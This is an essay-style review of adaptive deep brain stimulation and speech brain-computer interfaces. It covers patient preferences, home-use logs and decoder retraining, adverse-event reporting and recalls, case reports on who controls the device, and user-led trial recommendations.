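Patients' preferences are hard to interpret for the same reason. In ADAPT-PD, about 45% preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed fewer good hours with it. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients valued something the diaries didn't record, such as steadier symptoms or more confidence. Diaries are also noisy, so some patients who seemed to do worse probably didn't. The stimulation itself may also have affected how patients felt about it. The trial can't separate these explanations, because patients formed their preferences while the device was running.

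Patients can also reject the type of stimulation they rated higher. One of Busch's patients rated both well-being and movement higher on adaptive stimulation, but went back to continuous stimulation because of persistent trouble with walking. The score for general well-being evidently didn't capture what mattered most to that patient.

Researchers could ask patients again which mode they prefer after some days on the same continuous setting. If patients lost their enthusiasm for a mode once it was off, that would be a reason to look more closely, though people also forget how well a treatment worked.

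*Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices, mostly for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and tremor. Only one study included a dedicated ethics assessment. None evaluated effects on core aspects of a patient's identity or explicitly discussed cognitive liberty, meaning control over one's own mental processes. Fifteen measured quality of life after treatment, but only nine had measured it beforehand.

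A paper without an ethics section may still describe a careful study, and an ethics committee had usually approved the research. The missing measurements are more serious, because researchers can't go back and collect a baseline. Four of the papers reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour among people with epilepsy implants. One long-term study found these in 9.8% of participants, most of whom had a history of depression, but it had no comparison group and so can't establish whether the device contributed. A controlled trial in the same review found no significant difference between real and sham stimulation.

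### How far the clinician's limits protect people

Today's devices are usually considered unlikely to make large errors because a clinician sets the highest and lowest current. In *Adaptive DBS at Match Point* (2025), Sousa and Tinkhauser argue that some errors are unavoidable because no brain signal matches a patient's condition perfectly. They compare the device to Jannik Sinner, who won about 90% of his tennis matches in 2025 but only 56% of the points. Similarly, brief mistakes within the programmed range may not spoil the treatment, though Sousa and Tinkhauser add that nobody yet knows how many a patient can tolerate.

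An adaptive stimulator can deliver only currents that a clinician has allowed, even if it follows the heartbeat. Among the Berlin patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation at the same electrode contact, the upper limit averaged only 0.23 milliamps above their old constant current. But an allowed current can still be wrong for what the patient needs at that moment. The Parkinson's patient who blogged about his falls was under-treated for weeks at a current inside his limits.

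This protection still holds when the device relies on a fair amount of machine learning. In both gait studies, researchers trained a model beforehand and used it to switch between stimulation levels they had chosen. The model can pick the wrong level, but the clinician can test each one by watching the patient walk.

Testing in the clinic gives less assurance when software keeps changing its own rule after the patient leaves, because the clinician has tested some settings but not the rule that will later choose among them. Limits on current also don't restrict timing, and the intervention in the card game consisted entirely of timing one-second bursts. If a program could choose the current, frequency and pulse length from ten permitted values each, it would have 1,000 possible combinations, too many to test in an afternoon. DeepAxtiv's third component would have this problem if it adjusted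 stimulation without a clinician approving each change.

A limit on current protects patients least when the software learns from their approval. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that patients' own reports could help control adaptive stimulation. This is sensible for tremor, because patients can see whether their hands are shaking. In a device for depression, however, software that adjusts stimulation to raise the patient's ratings could gradually induce euphoria without exceeding the limit. A safer design would let the software generate a new stimulation rule but keep the old one running until the patient and psychiatrist had compared the two.

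## Home-use logs and safety records

Unlike approved stimulators, Casey Harrell's speech BCI keeps retraining its own decoder at home, with no clinician checking each change. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record so far of a speech BCI in daily life. In about 3,800 hours of use, Harrell produced 183,060 sentences, or nearly two million words. He averaged 56 words a minute, up from about six with a head-operated mouse.

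For the first nine months after surgery, the participant could use the system only with a research assistant present. From day 281, his care partners could connect the equipment themselves, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. Setup took them about 20 minutes, after which he could use the system for up to 19 hours without help.

### Why 99% of words became 53% of sentences

The device got more than 99% of the words right when Harrell copied sentences from a screen. When he chose his own words, he rated 53.3% of his sentences exactly right, corrected another 12.9%, left 26.1% as "mostly correct", and rated the remaining 7.7% incorrect.

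Much of the gap comes from counting sentences instead of words. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If each word had an independent 99% chance of being right, about 90% of such sentences would contain no mistakes. At 94% per word, only about half would. He also rated strictly, counting "cats" for "cat" as a mistake, and he often ran several sentences together and rated them as one.

He also spoke differently at home, where he came to prefer mouthing words silently because it took less effort. In the copying tests, silent speech was faster than using his voice, at 50 words a minute instead of about 31, but accuracy fell from more than 99% to 96.5%. The best copying score, 99.2%, also came from a newer decoder that the researchers installed on day 600, so an older one produced most of the sentences in the log.

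Harrell called a sentence mostly correct if about two-thirds of its words were right. The published totals don't list his "one word wrong" rating separately, so the 26.1% probably includes those sentences too. One mostly correct sentence was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which would lead a friend to ask what he meant.

If a patient tries to say "I stopped the new tablets on Monday" and the screen shows "I started the new tablets on Monday", six of the seven words are right, but a doctor might not ask about the sentence and could prescribe the wrong dose. In a lawyer's office, the screen could show "my brother" instead of "my mother" in a sentence about who should make decisions for the patient. About a third of Harrell's sentences kept at least one error. At that rate, 13 or 14 of every 40 sentences he said in an appointment would contain an error. Most would be harmless,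 and he would probably take more care than at dinner. He could also go back to using his voice for the sentences that matter, if he had the energy.

### Catching mistakes

Words appear on the screen as Harrell tries to speak. When he stops, the software decodes the whole sentence again with larger language models, which typically takes two or three seconds. The final version can differ from the words he first saw, so he has to read it again. He can then replace wrong words using his eyes or a cursor, rate the sentence, and choose whether the computer says it aloud. This lets him stop a bad sentence before anyone hears it, though people who can see the screen may already have read it.

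In the 23,566 sentences he corrected, he changed 12.7% of the words, or slightly more than one per sentence. He seems to have corrected sentences that were nearly right and left many of the worse ones alone. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that stopping to confirm a sentence can interrupt a speaker's turn. Correcting a sentence can also interrupt it, and a man who has waited years to join in a conversation may accept a small error to avoid replying after the subject has changed.

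Harrell can also turn on a privacy mode, which puts a red border around the screen. The device then works as usual but saves nothing. This is a good answer to the problem Tobias Weinberg had when he began censoring himself because an app was logging him. But the log then leaves out Harrell's most private conversations, where a wrong word could do the most damage. Harrell can also switch the bad-language filter on or off in his menu.

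### Learning in the background

Brain signals shift from day to day, and older BCIs made their users stop and recalibrate. Harrell's device does most of this while he talks:

1. Once he has produced five or six sentences, it creates a new set of adjustments for that day.
2. It puts about two-thirds of his new sentences into a training set and holds the rest back as a test.
3. It trains briefly on the day's sentences, mixed with some from three earlier days.
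4. It adopts the new version only if that version does better on the held-back sentences.

The fourth step is a sensible precaution, but Harrell's own approval largely determines which answers count as correct. Suppose he tries to say "weary", the screen shows "worried", and he marks the sentence correct because he is too tired to fix it. The software could learn to read that brain activity as "worried". If he approved the same mistake in a held-back sentence, the test would count it as a success. One such error would hardly matter among thousands of sentences, but a habit of approving words that are almost right might, and his accuracy ratings wouldn't reveal it.

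There is some evidence against serious drift. The decoder stayed accurate in copying tests, where the researchers knew the right answer, and more than 90% of the electrodes in each array kept detecting activity for over 19 months. But the participant is unlikely to develop such habits when copying sentences. To check for drift, the researchers could keep a frozen copy of the decoder, run it each month on the same signals as the current one, and ask him about a sample of sentences where the two disagreed.

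A frozen decoder could also be useful in an emergency. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* describes a man with ALS who used six spoken commands for three months without any retraining, with a median accuracy of 90.59%. Six commands are far easier to tell apart than 125,000 words, but a speech BCI could reserve a few commands, such as "stop" and "pain", that background learning never alters.

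### One man as speaker and judge

The accuracy figures for home use are based on Harrell's own ratings. He had a reason to be honest, because he knew the ratings would help train his device. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences, which could be as many as 1,800. Card and colleagues had no way to check this estimate.

The share of sentences he rated correct rose over the months. The decoder certainly improved, but he may also have learned which phrases it handles well, or become less strict. His ratings alone can't separate these explanations. Learning which phrases work would matter most for the question of steering, because if he avoided the words the device gets wrong, it would have narrowed his vocabulary. Every sentence he produced could still be exactly what he tried to say, and nobody asked him to rate whether he was avoiding words.

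Outsiders can't look for such a change either, because the team keeps his transcripts private to protect him. As a compromise, the team could publish monthly counts, such as how many different words he used and how often he abandoned a sentence and rephrased it. But these counts would describe one man who works closely with the researchers, and another user might make far fewer corrections.

### Counting people, days and pulses

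Records of physical harm from implanted BCIs are also thin. In October 2026, Xing, Zhang and Tu reviewed them in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*. They cite an earlier count of 67 implanted people across 165 publications. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* identified 80 people in 112 studies, only 17.9% of which assessed clinical outcomes. Some people appear in more than one paper. Harrell is the man in the log, one of the four people in the inner-speech experiments, and the only participant in the 2024 study by Card and colleagues, so adding up the participants in those papers would count him three times.

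The studies also measure exposure differently and count different kinds of events, so a common rate wouldn't mean much. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* reports 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, in 14 people with electrodes in the motor cortex over a combined 12,203 days. The SWITCH trial of a device placed in a vein in the brain recorded eight mild effects in four people followed for only 12 months. Both work out at about two events per person per year, but about half of the BrainGate events were skin problems around the incision or the connector on the head, while SWITCH's were mostly bruising and other effects of the procedure. A third study counted 53 lingering sensations in five people who had received more than 170 million pulses of stimulation.

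Follow-up often stops too early or misses what matters to the user. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used an implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. Her use declined after about the sixth year and ended after seven and a half, when her control became unreliable. Nobody found a technical malfunction, so a list of device failures would not have shown that she could no longer rely on the implant to communicate.

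Xing and colleagues propose a common dataset for every implant. It would record:

- the person's condition, medication and a tested fallback before surgery
- the exact hardware, software and position of the implant
- days implanted, hours of active use, and the dates of each software version
- repeated checks of health, function, reliance on the device and the burden on carers
- the course of each adverse event
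- what finally happened, including whether the person lost support for the device

The version dates would be especially useful for devices that contain AI. Without the dates, investigators could blame an update for a fault in the previous version. But version dates suit software that changes now and then, and Harrell's decoder can change several times a day, so his team would need to save each new set of adjustments with the time it took effect.

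The dataset has no specific field for whether the device's output matched what the person intended, or whether their mood or wishes had changed. Xing and colleagues regard effects on thinking and mood as a finding from other kinds of brain stimulation, not an established risk of BCIs. That is reasonable for a device that only reads from the brain, but some BCIs already stimulate it too, and researchers can't establish this risk unless studies record these effects. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still needs testing across several centres.

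### What people report about approved devices

Cochlear implants and brain stimulators have many more users. In the United States, reports of harm go into an FDA database called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals have to report some events, and patients, relatives and clinicians can submit reports voluntarily. The database doesn't record how many people use each device without complaint, so it can reveal a problem but not how common the problem is.

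Habib, Bishay and colleagues (2026), in *Cochlear Implant Complications and Outcomes*, counted 33,487 device problems in reports about cochlear implants from 2016 to 2024. Their yearly figures add up to 9,074 problems with unexpected results or output and 1,049 with handling or software. More than a third fell under "idiopathic/other". They sorted everything into 18 themes, including infection, pain and electrical faults, but none concerned mood, wishes or agency. If a processor removed the sound of a doorbell, the fault could in principle be recorded under unexpected output, but only if the wearer found out about it.

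Publicity also affects how many problems get reported. Implants made by Advanced Bionics accounted for fewer than 2% of the device problems before 2020 and 42% in 2020. In February of that year, Advanced Bionics (2020) wrote to users that body fluid was getting into the electrodes of some implants and degrading hearing. The jump probably reflects both real failures and reports from people who now had an explanation for what they were hearing. Manufacturers of adaptive devices might get more reports of gradual changes if they told patients which changes to look for.

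A single clinic can calculate a rate because it knows how many people it has treated. *Implantation and reimplantation* reports that surgeons in Freiburg replaced cochlear implants 214 times over a period with 4,036 implant procedures, a rate of about 5%. But that figure covers only faults and medical problems serious enough to justify another operation.

*Characterizing Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation Devices* (Bennett, MacGuire and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten years of MAUDE reports on brain stimulators for Parkinson's symptoms other than tremor. It found 221 complications, including 36 infections, 19 electrodes that had moved and 14 bleeds in the brain. One patient complained of impulsivity. There were no reports of depression, suicide or confusion, even though the clinical studies it cites found depression in up to 12% of people with Parkinson's disease and confusion in up to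 13%.

Bennett and colleagues attribute those conditions mainly to the disease. They may be right, but the database could still undercount mood changes caused by stimulation, because patients and doctors won't report them if they put every change of mood down to Parkinson's. The reports also came mostly from one manufacturer's devices and from before adaptive stimulation went on sale, so they can't be used to tell whether adaptive devices affect mood differently.

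### Software faults that led to recalls

Some software faults have directly changed what a device delivered. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Liberta RC, Implantable Pulse Generator* (2024) concerns 302 Abbott brain stimulators that switched off about every 50 days after activation. The recorded cause is "software design". A common type of millisecond counter reaches its maximum after 49.7 days, which may explain the shutoffs. Abbott stopped new implants in May 2024 and offered a wireless fix in August, so a patient could have lost treatment at least once while waiting.

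Another fault was in the tablet software that clinicians use to program Medtronic's Percept PC stimulator. Consumer Recalls USA's *Medtronic Neuromodulation recalls A610 Clinician Programmer Application* reports that the cycling feature, which pauses and restarts stimulation, did not copy properly when a clinician copied settings from an old stimulator to its replacement. RecallCheck's *A610 Clinician Programmer Application for Deep Brain Stimulation* lists 5,332 downloads of the software. This fault could be harder to notice than a complete shutdown because the patient would still get stimulation, but in the wrong pattern.

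A fault in a similar Medtronic program affected stimulators that treat pain. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0996-2026* describes an error message that clinicians could not clear. In rare cases the stimulator could not restart, the pain returned, and the patient needed surgery to replace the implant.

Recalls over altered sound are harder to find. According to FDA records, Advanced Bionics recalled four units of one cochlear sound processor model in 2019 because they had the wrong firmware. A wearer who had never used the correct firmware might not have noticed a problem.

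The system can pick up very small faults. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall HiResolution Bionic Ear System* (2026), for example, concerns two sound processors whose packaging label did not match the product. But in all these cases, something differed from the manufacturer's specification. A stimulator could make its user euphoric at a permitted current, or a speech device could gradually come to favour agreeable sentences, while still fully meeting its specification.

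AI has not changed this picture much so far. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 such devices by August 2024. The recalled devices included two of the six implanted ones, too few to estimate a rate. Most of the 903 help doctors read scans and do not alter the person who has to report a fault, as a neural prosthesis can.

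### "The device changed what I wanted"

If a patient did make that complaint, whoever filed the report would have to turn it into codes. One set of codes describes what happened to the patient, and the FDA tells people filing reports to choose the most detailed ones that apply. A separate set describes what went wrong with the device. Both sets correspond to terms that regulators in several countries share through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF).

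For effects on patients, a consultation text from IMDRF (2021) includes a broad category called "Mental, Emotional and Behavioural Disorders". It would cover gambling or sudden impulsivity, but not a gradual loss of interest in disagreeing with people unless someone judged that to be a disorder.

The device problem is harder to code. Ren and colleagues list categories for software, output and usage, among others, but none would describe the problem well if the stimulator had followed its program and stayed within its limits. The reporter might choose "no identified device or problem". The codes would then record a symptom in a patient whose device was apparently working, but not her claim that the device had caused it.

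Her own words could be preserved in the written description that accompanies a report, which is where Bennett and colleagues found the complaint of impulsivity. Analysts could search those descriptions for phrases such as "not myself". A dedicated code would make the search easier, but IMDRF accepts proposals for new terms in its *Adverse Events Terminology* only from national authorities and stakeholder organisations, so she could not propose one herself, though a patients' association might be able to.

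Even a perfect code would not capture patient X's case, because she enjoyed her euphoria and had no reason to complain. Her relatives could file a report if they suspected the implant and knew they were allowed to. A clinic could learn more by asking every patient, and someone who knows the patient well, the same few questions each year about whether the patient's wishes have changed. It would then also know how many people had answered no.

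## Case reports and interviews: who users say is in charge

An adverse-event form leaves little room to explain a claim that a device changed what somebody wanted. A psychiatrist who has treated the patient for years can give the full history in a case report, and an interviewer can spend an hour asking about it. In five well-known cases, somebody had to decide whose wishes to follow about a device, and did not always follow the user's.

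### A choice made while lucid

In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Albert Leentjens, a psychiatrist in Maastricht, and his colleagues described a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received a brain stimulator, it was making him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not get out of bed, and no setting avoided both problems.

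The patient's remaining options were a nursing home, where he would be lucid and bedridden, or a long-stay psychiatric ward, where he would be manic but able to move about and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent to make this decision while the stimulator was not affecting him, so they relied on the answer he gave then. He chose the ward and entered it under a legal order.

This gave the decision he made while lucid priority over what he might want while manic. If he had later demanded to leave, his doctors could have refused because of what he had told them without the stimulation. That was probably the best answer available, but being lucid did not make him impartial. He was bedridden when he chose, and he had to remember or imagine life with the stimulation on. He had no healthy state from which to compare the two. His doctors could have turned the current down every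 few months and asked again, which would have given him a miserable day each time but shown whether his answer was stable.

Philosophers have offered elaborate interpretations of his choice, though he may simply have hated lying in bed. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, notes that Felicitas Kraemer thinks the choice had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity, or being true to oneself, while Walter Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter finds such disputes somewhat speculative and points out that Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony.

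Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) retell the case in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* and add that the range of usable settings had narrowed as the patient's disease progressed. An adaptive stimulator that followed his beta rhythm could have hidden that narrowing. It might have raised the current to relieve his stiffness until he became manic, without anyone asking him whether he accepted mania in exchange for being able to move.

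### A request to be happier

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses a 2012 paper about a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which causes intrusive thoughts and repeated rituals. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. A neurologist tried several strengths of current and asked him how he felt at each. One made him blissful, but they settled on a weaker one that left him feeling more or less normal. The next day, before going home, he asked the neurologist to turn up the current because he wanted to be a little happier, but the neurologist refused.

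Nautilus asks who should decide the level, the doctors or "the person whose brain is on the line". This patient had a stronger claim to decide than the manic man, since he apparently still had his judgement, and wanting to be happier is not a symptom. The arguments against him were practical. Nobody had shown that a permanently higher setting would help him, and it might have made him manic. But these are also reasons to try the higher setting for a few days under supervision, with an agreement to turn it down afterwards.

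Patients with stimulators can't easily get around a neurologist's refusal. Leentjens and colleagues point out that people on medication can take less of it or stop against their doctor's advice, whereas people with stimulators largely depend on a doctor for their settings. Some researchers want to keep it that way. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020), one of the 23 researchers interviewed called it "a wise precaution" that patients can switch the device on or off but can't adjust it, because people might abuse stimulation of the reward system.

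### When the company disappears

The Australian woman whose implant warned her of seizures had no such conflict with her device, because she decided what to do about each warning. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues told her story in 2023. She and her husband tried to buy the implant when the company ran out of money, but she had to have it removed.

She could decide how to use the warnings, but not whether to keep the device that gave them. People who join a trial normally agree that it will end, so she had arguably accepted this, but she did so before she knew what living with the warnings would be like. The case of the euphoric patient X is a reason to trust what people wanted before surgery over what they want afterwards, while hers is a reason to do the opposite, because she had learned from using the device that she could go out without fearing a seizure.

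Most users of retinal implants made by the American company Second Sight were customers rather than trial volunteers. More than 350 people had received its implants by the time it stopped making them and nearly went out of business in 2020. Nobody forced these users to have the electrodes removed from their eyes, but they could no longer count on the company to repair the glasses and processor that made the electrodes useful. One broken part could end a person's artificial vision, so regulatory approval had not protected users from the kind of loss the Australian woman suffered.

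Devices that contain AI may depend on their makers even more. A language model that runs on a company's servers stops when the company stops paying for them, and a decoder that needs retraining gets worse if nobody maintains the software. Nine of the 23 researchers in the study by Muñoz and colleagues raised the problem of care after a trial. One described giving participants rechargeable stimulators that did not sense brain activity, with batteries expected to last about nine years. This keeps the treatment going without the adaptive part, but a speech BCI has no similar fallback.

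### Drafted by Grok

Bradford Smith has ALS, cannot speak, and was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, which lets him control a computer cursor. In 2025 he invited questions on the social network X and wrote that he was typing with his brain. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* reports that one reply contained several of the long dashes that chatbots often use. Smith confirmed that he had asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to produce full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told MIT Technology Review.

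This is hard to fault as a statement of responsibility. Smith could refuse to post a draft he disliked, and a minister also answers for a speech that an aide wrote. But it doesn't settle who supplied the ideas. In the reply with the dashes, the cursor is described as behaving "like a drunk mouse" early in his training. People who asked him what the implant was like would want to know whether that comparison was his, but they couldn't tell from the post.

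Smith was also candid about a time when a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses. Smith picked the software's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, and a synthetic copy of his old voice spoke it. He called the idea creative and funny. He chose it freely, but only from the options the software gave him, as the volunteers did in the experiments on writing suggestions. His friend would naturally have assumed that Smith had thought of the joke himself.

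Musk controls Neuralink, Grok and X, and Tangermann asks whether he could be influencing Smith's answers. The article gives no evidence that he was. Smith openly admires Musk, so praise for Neuralink could be Smith's own opinion, a tendency of the chatbot, or both. Smith could help readers by posting the text he gave to Grok beside the finished reply. This would take little extra effort and would show how much Grok had added, though not whether earlier suggestions had already shaped what he typed.

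### Which stories get written down

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* describes Mr B., a 59-year-old man who had lived with OCD for 46 years. After he received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, he developed a passion for Johnny Cash. When the stimulation stopped, he went back to his old favourites. This was an unplanned version of the withdrawal test, and it is fairly convincing evidence that the current affected his taste. But doctors tend to write up patients who surprise them, so case reports like this one can't show how often stimulation changes a patient's taste.

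Leentjens and colleagues warn that this bias is a serious danger when the evidence for new uses of brain stimulation comes from case histories and small series. They cite a proposal for central registers of every patient treated for a condition where the therapy is still unproven. Without such a register, case reports can show that an effect occurs but not how often it does.

Other evidence suggests that the manic man's predicament is rare. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience* summarises earlier trials in people with OCD. Many of these trials reported hypomania, a milder form of mania, in some patients, usually for no more than a few days. One patient became fully manic. In all these cases the problem went away after doctors adjusted the settings, which the Dutch team could not achieve. However, most of the OCD patients had electrodes in other parts of the brain, so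 the comparison is loose.

The five cases also involve very little adaptive software. Both stimulators delivered whatever current a doctor had chosen. The cases are useful for deciding whom a device should serve, but they can't show how people react when an algorithm makes the adjustments.

### Less control of the device, more control of life

A better way to find typical patients is to approach everyone who comes through a clinic. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) did this in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*. They invited 59 people about to have surgery for Parkinson's disease, and 52 took part. Before surgery and three and six months afterwards, participants marked on a scale from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to control their stimulator's settings, and on another how much control they had over their lives.

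The researchers expected participants to report more control over their lives and to want more control over the stimulator. The first rating rose, but the second fell. Improvement in movement did not explain either change. People whose sense of control over life rose most tended to lose the most interest in controlling the settings, although the correlation was weak (−0.31), accounting for about a tenth of the variation.

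Interviews with 39 of them give some idea why. The table shows the share who raised each theme. Many raised more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the person wanted | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| To control the settings | 49% | 51% | 31% |
| To share control with the clinical team | 46% | 33% | 49% |
| No control beyond on and off | 54% | 59% | 77% |

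Before and after surgery, users who wanted control cited their right to run their own bodies, symptoms that changed between appointments, or long trips to the clinic. Those who did not want it said they trusted the team or were afraid of hurting themselves. One said of the person who programmed the device, "she does it and that's working great".

The patients' willingness to give up control does not justify automation. They had constant stimulation and joined the study between 2009 and 2011, long before adaptive devices reached the market, and they gave up control to a specialist they could telephone. Merner and colleagues also cite a study by Eran Klein and colleagues that asked people with ordinary stimulators for depression or OCD about closed-loop ones. Most of them did not want sole or primary control either and preferred the clinical team to handle the settings, but an algorithm takes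 some of those decisions away from the team as well.

The patients most eager to adjust their own settings wanted to respond to symptoms that came and went during the day. They might stop asking for the controls if an adaptive stimulator did this well, but if it did so badly, they would have more reason to want them, as the man who blogged about his falls did.

### Where patients and ethicists disagree

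Some ethicists argue that brain stimulation estranges people from themselves and takes control away from them. Richter quotes patients with Parkinson's disease whose testimony supports this: "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll". Others argue that stimulation can increase a person's autonomy, and most of the patients interviewed by Merner and colleagues would probably agree. Before surgery, 54% talked about Parkinson's symptoms and difficulties reducing their control over life, compared with 23% six months after surgery.

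Patients and ethicists are partly talking about different things. A man who can button his own shirt again has more control over his morning, but an ethicist concerned with who controls the device will see a loss of control, because a clinic now sets the current in his brain. Richter notes that a patient may take "autonomy" to mean independence when the researcher means self-determination. Answers to a questionnaire about whether the device has affected someone's autonomy could then make two people appear to agree when they don't.

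Richter suggests separating levels of autonomy. A device can take over operational decisions, such as when to send a pulse, and perhaps some strategic ones, without threatening the patient's moral autonomy, which includes responsibility for what she does. This distinction explains why most people don't resent a device that stops their tremor. It is less helpful for a depression stimulator, because many small adjustments to mood over time can affect what a person thinks is worth doing.

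Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, found 36 such studies, all from Western countries. Of these, 26 were on deep brain stimulation and 19 on Parkinson's disease. Autonomy was a central theme in 20 studies, many of which reported that the technology had improved it. But the studies concentrated on usability and other technical matters, and relatively neglected agency, identity and how people see themselves. If a study didn't ask users whether they still felt like themselves, the fact that none reported a change is poor evidence that they did.

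Half of the studies had 15 participants or fewer, and three had only one. The studies also overlap, since the 52 patients whom Merner's team followed appear twice in the list, once in an earlier paper on their goals for treatment. In one of the smaller studies, researchers interviewed six people with seizure-warning implants like the Australian woman's. According to Merner and colleagues, some felt more in control with the device and some felt less. This shows that users differ, but six people are too few to establish which reaction is more common.

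Researchers who build adaptive stimulators share some of the ethicists' worries. In the study by Muñoz and colleagues, 13 researchers (57%) raised patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. More raised data privacy (91%), safety (83%) and informed consent (74%), and fewer raised personality and identity (30%). The interviewers asked directly about automatic adjustment, which may have prompted some of the concern about control. These figures don't measure how worried the researchers were.

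The researchers' examples are more informative than the percentages. One researcher imagined a stimulator that mistakes a patient's happiness at a family wedding for hypomania and brings the depression back. Another wondered whether someone can consent to a treatment that keeps changing. A third suggested that the device could alert the patient before turning itself down, so the patient could override it. This would work for dyskinesia, which people can often see, but an alert for every small adjustment would soon be exhausting.

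People deciding whether to have an adaptive stimulator tend to think about things other than who will be in charge. Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021), in *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, interviewed 21 people who had joined trials, 20 of their caregivers and 10 people who had declined. Of the patients, 17 hoped for symptom relief, 14 mentioned a poor or declining quality of life and 11 wanted to help science or other people. One patient, unable to afford the operation, had given up on getting better until the trial offered it free.

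The people who declined mostly had practical reasons that had little to do with the adaptive technology, though some did not want to be the first to try it. This suggests that fear of losing control to a machine keeps few people out of trials, but it is weaker evidence that people are comfortable with automatic adjustment. Ten people is a small sample, four others who declined the trial did not give an interview, and someone who turns down brain surgery because of the practical burden may never consider the algorithm.

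A patient with no other treatment left can accept an arrangement she would reject if she had alternatives. After about 13 years of illness, one patient told the interviewers, "Anything's worth trying at this point." That is a sound reason to have the operation, but agreeing to it should not count as approval of everything the software later does.

### A witness whose mood the device sets

*The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* reports interviews with 14 OCD patients who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. One said, "I am back again: I can feel myself again." Another compared the effect to suddenly being very much in love. A third felt more indifferent ("What do I care?") when the current came on, but also happier and less anxious.

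Leentjens and colleagues argue that the ethical question is whether the patient finds a change in their sense of self disruptive or liberating, not whether the change occurs, since divorce and bereavement also change people. This standard is humane and correctly avoids treating recovery from OCD as damage, but stimulation can also alter how the patient answers. The person who felt she was herself again may have been right, but someone in a manic state might say the same words with equal conviction. One of the 36 studies that Starke's team reviewed takes its title from a remark about the settings, "Woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down." The study covers psychiatric symptoms after surgery for Parkinson's disease.

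Patients are still the best source on what stimulation feels like, but they notice sudden changes better than slow ones. One of the OCD patients went from gloom to what felt like thriving within about two minutes of the device coming on. The change was fast enough for the patient to compare the two states, and the patient called the difference "very strange". A device that shifted someone's mood slightly each week would give no such contrast. The patients most likely to have adaptive stimulators for depression may therefore find it harder to notice an effect than the people researchers have interviewed so far.

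Family members can supply some of the missing comparison, but they aren't neutral. In the trials studied by Outram and colleagues, caregivers and patients saw the decision differently. Half of the caregivers mentioned hoping the device would relieve symptoms, compared with four-fifths of the patients, and only one caregiver mentioned altruism. An interviewer who wants to know whether a patient has changed should talk to the two separately and expect them to disagree sometimes, even when the device has caused no problem.

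### What users ask for

Researchers chose the questions in all these studies. In November 2026, people who had volunteered for trials of implanted BCIs published their own recommendations, BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026). These cover 13 areas, from finding out about a trial to what happens when it ends. The coalition is a forum led by trial participants. Its members developed the recommendations through a year of online discussions with two academics, who organised the process and helped with the drafting.

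The first of them concern who decides whether someone takes part. Healthcare professionals are sometimes reluctant to mention trials to possible candidates. The coalition wants them to tell patients about trials and let them choose, and adds that sharing this information should not count as a recommendation to join. It also wants candidates to get help judging a trial's quality, including its surgical support and its plans for afterwards, and contact details for people who have been through one.

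Ian Burkhart, who founded the coalition, was paralysed from the chest down in a diving accident in 2010 and later had an array of 96 electrodes in his brain for seven and a half years. He went to the laboratory two or three days a week for four hours at a time, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Under the guidelines, researchers should recognise and compensate such work, and Burkhart suggests that participants might like credit as co-authors. Payment can complicate consent, because a person who needs the money may find it harder to leave the trial. But a volunteer whom researchers treat as a colleague can more easily tell them when the decoder keeps getting something wrong.

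The coalition regards brain data as the participant's personal information. It wants participants to be able to access their data at any time and show it to their own doctors, despite embargoes or non-disclosure agreements. This may be the coalition's most useful request for devices that contain AI. Participants who suspected that the software was changing their words or mood could take the recordings to someone outside the company, though they would also need the device's outputs and the dates of its software versions.

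Under the guidelines, researchers ending a trial should maintain devices for a reasonable period, give people plenty of time to prepare for removal, and set aside extra money to support those who need the surgery. Burkhart's implant let him move his arm again, but he lost that ability in 2021, when the device had to be removed because of an infection where a cable entered his scalp. A promise to maintain the device could not have prevented this, but time to prepare beforehand and support afterwards can make such a loss easier to bear.

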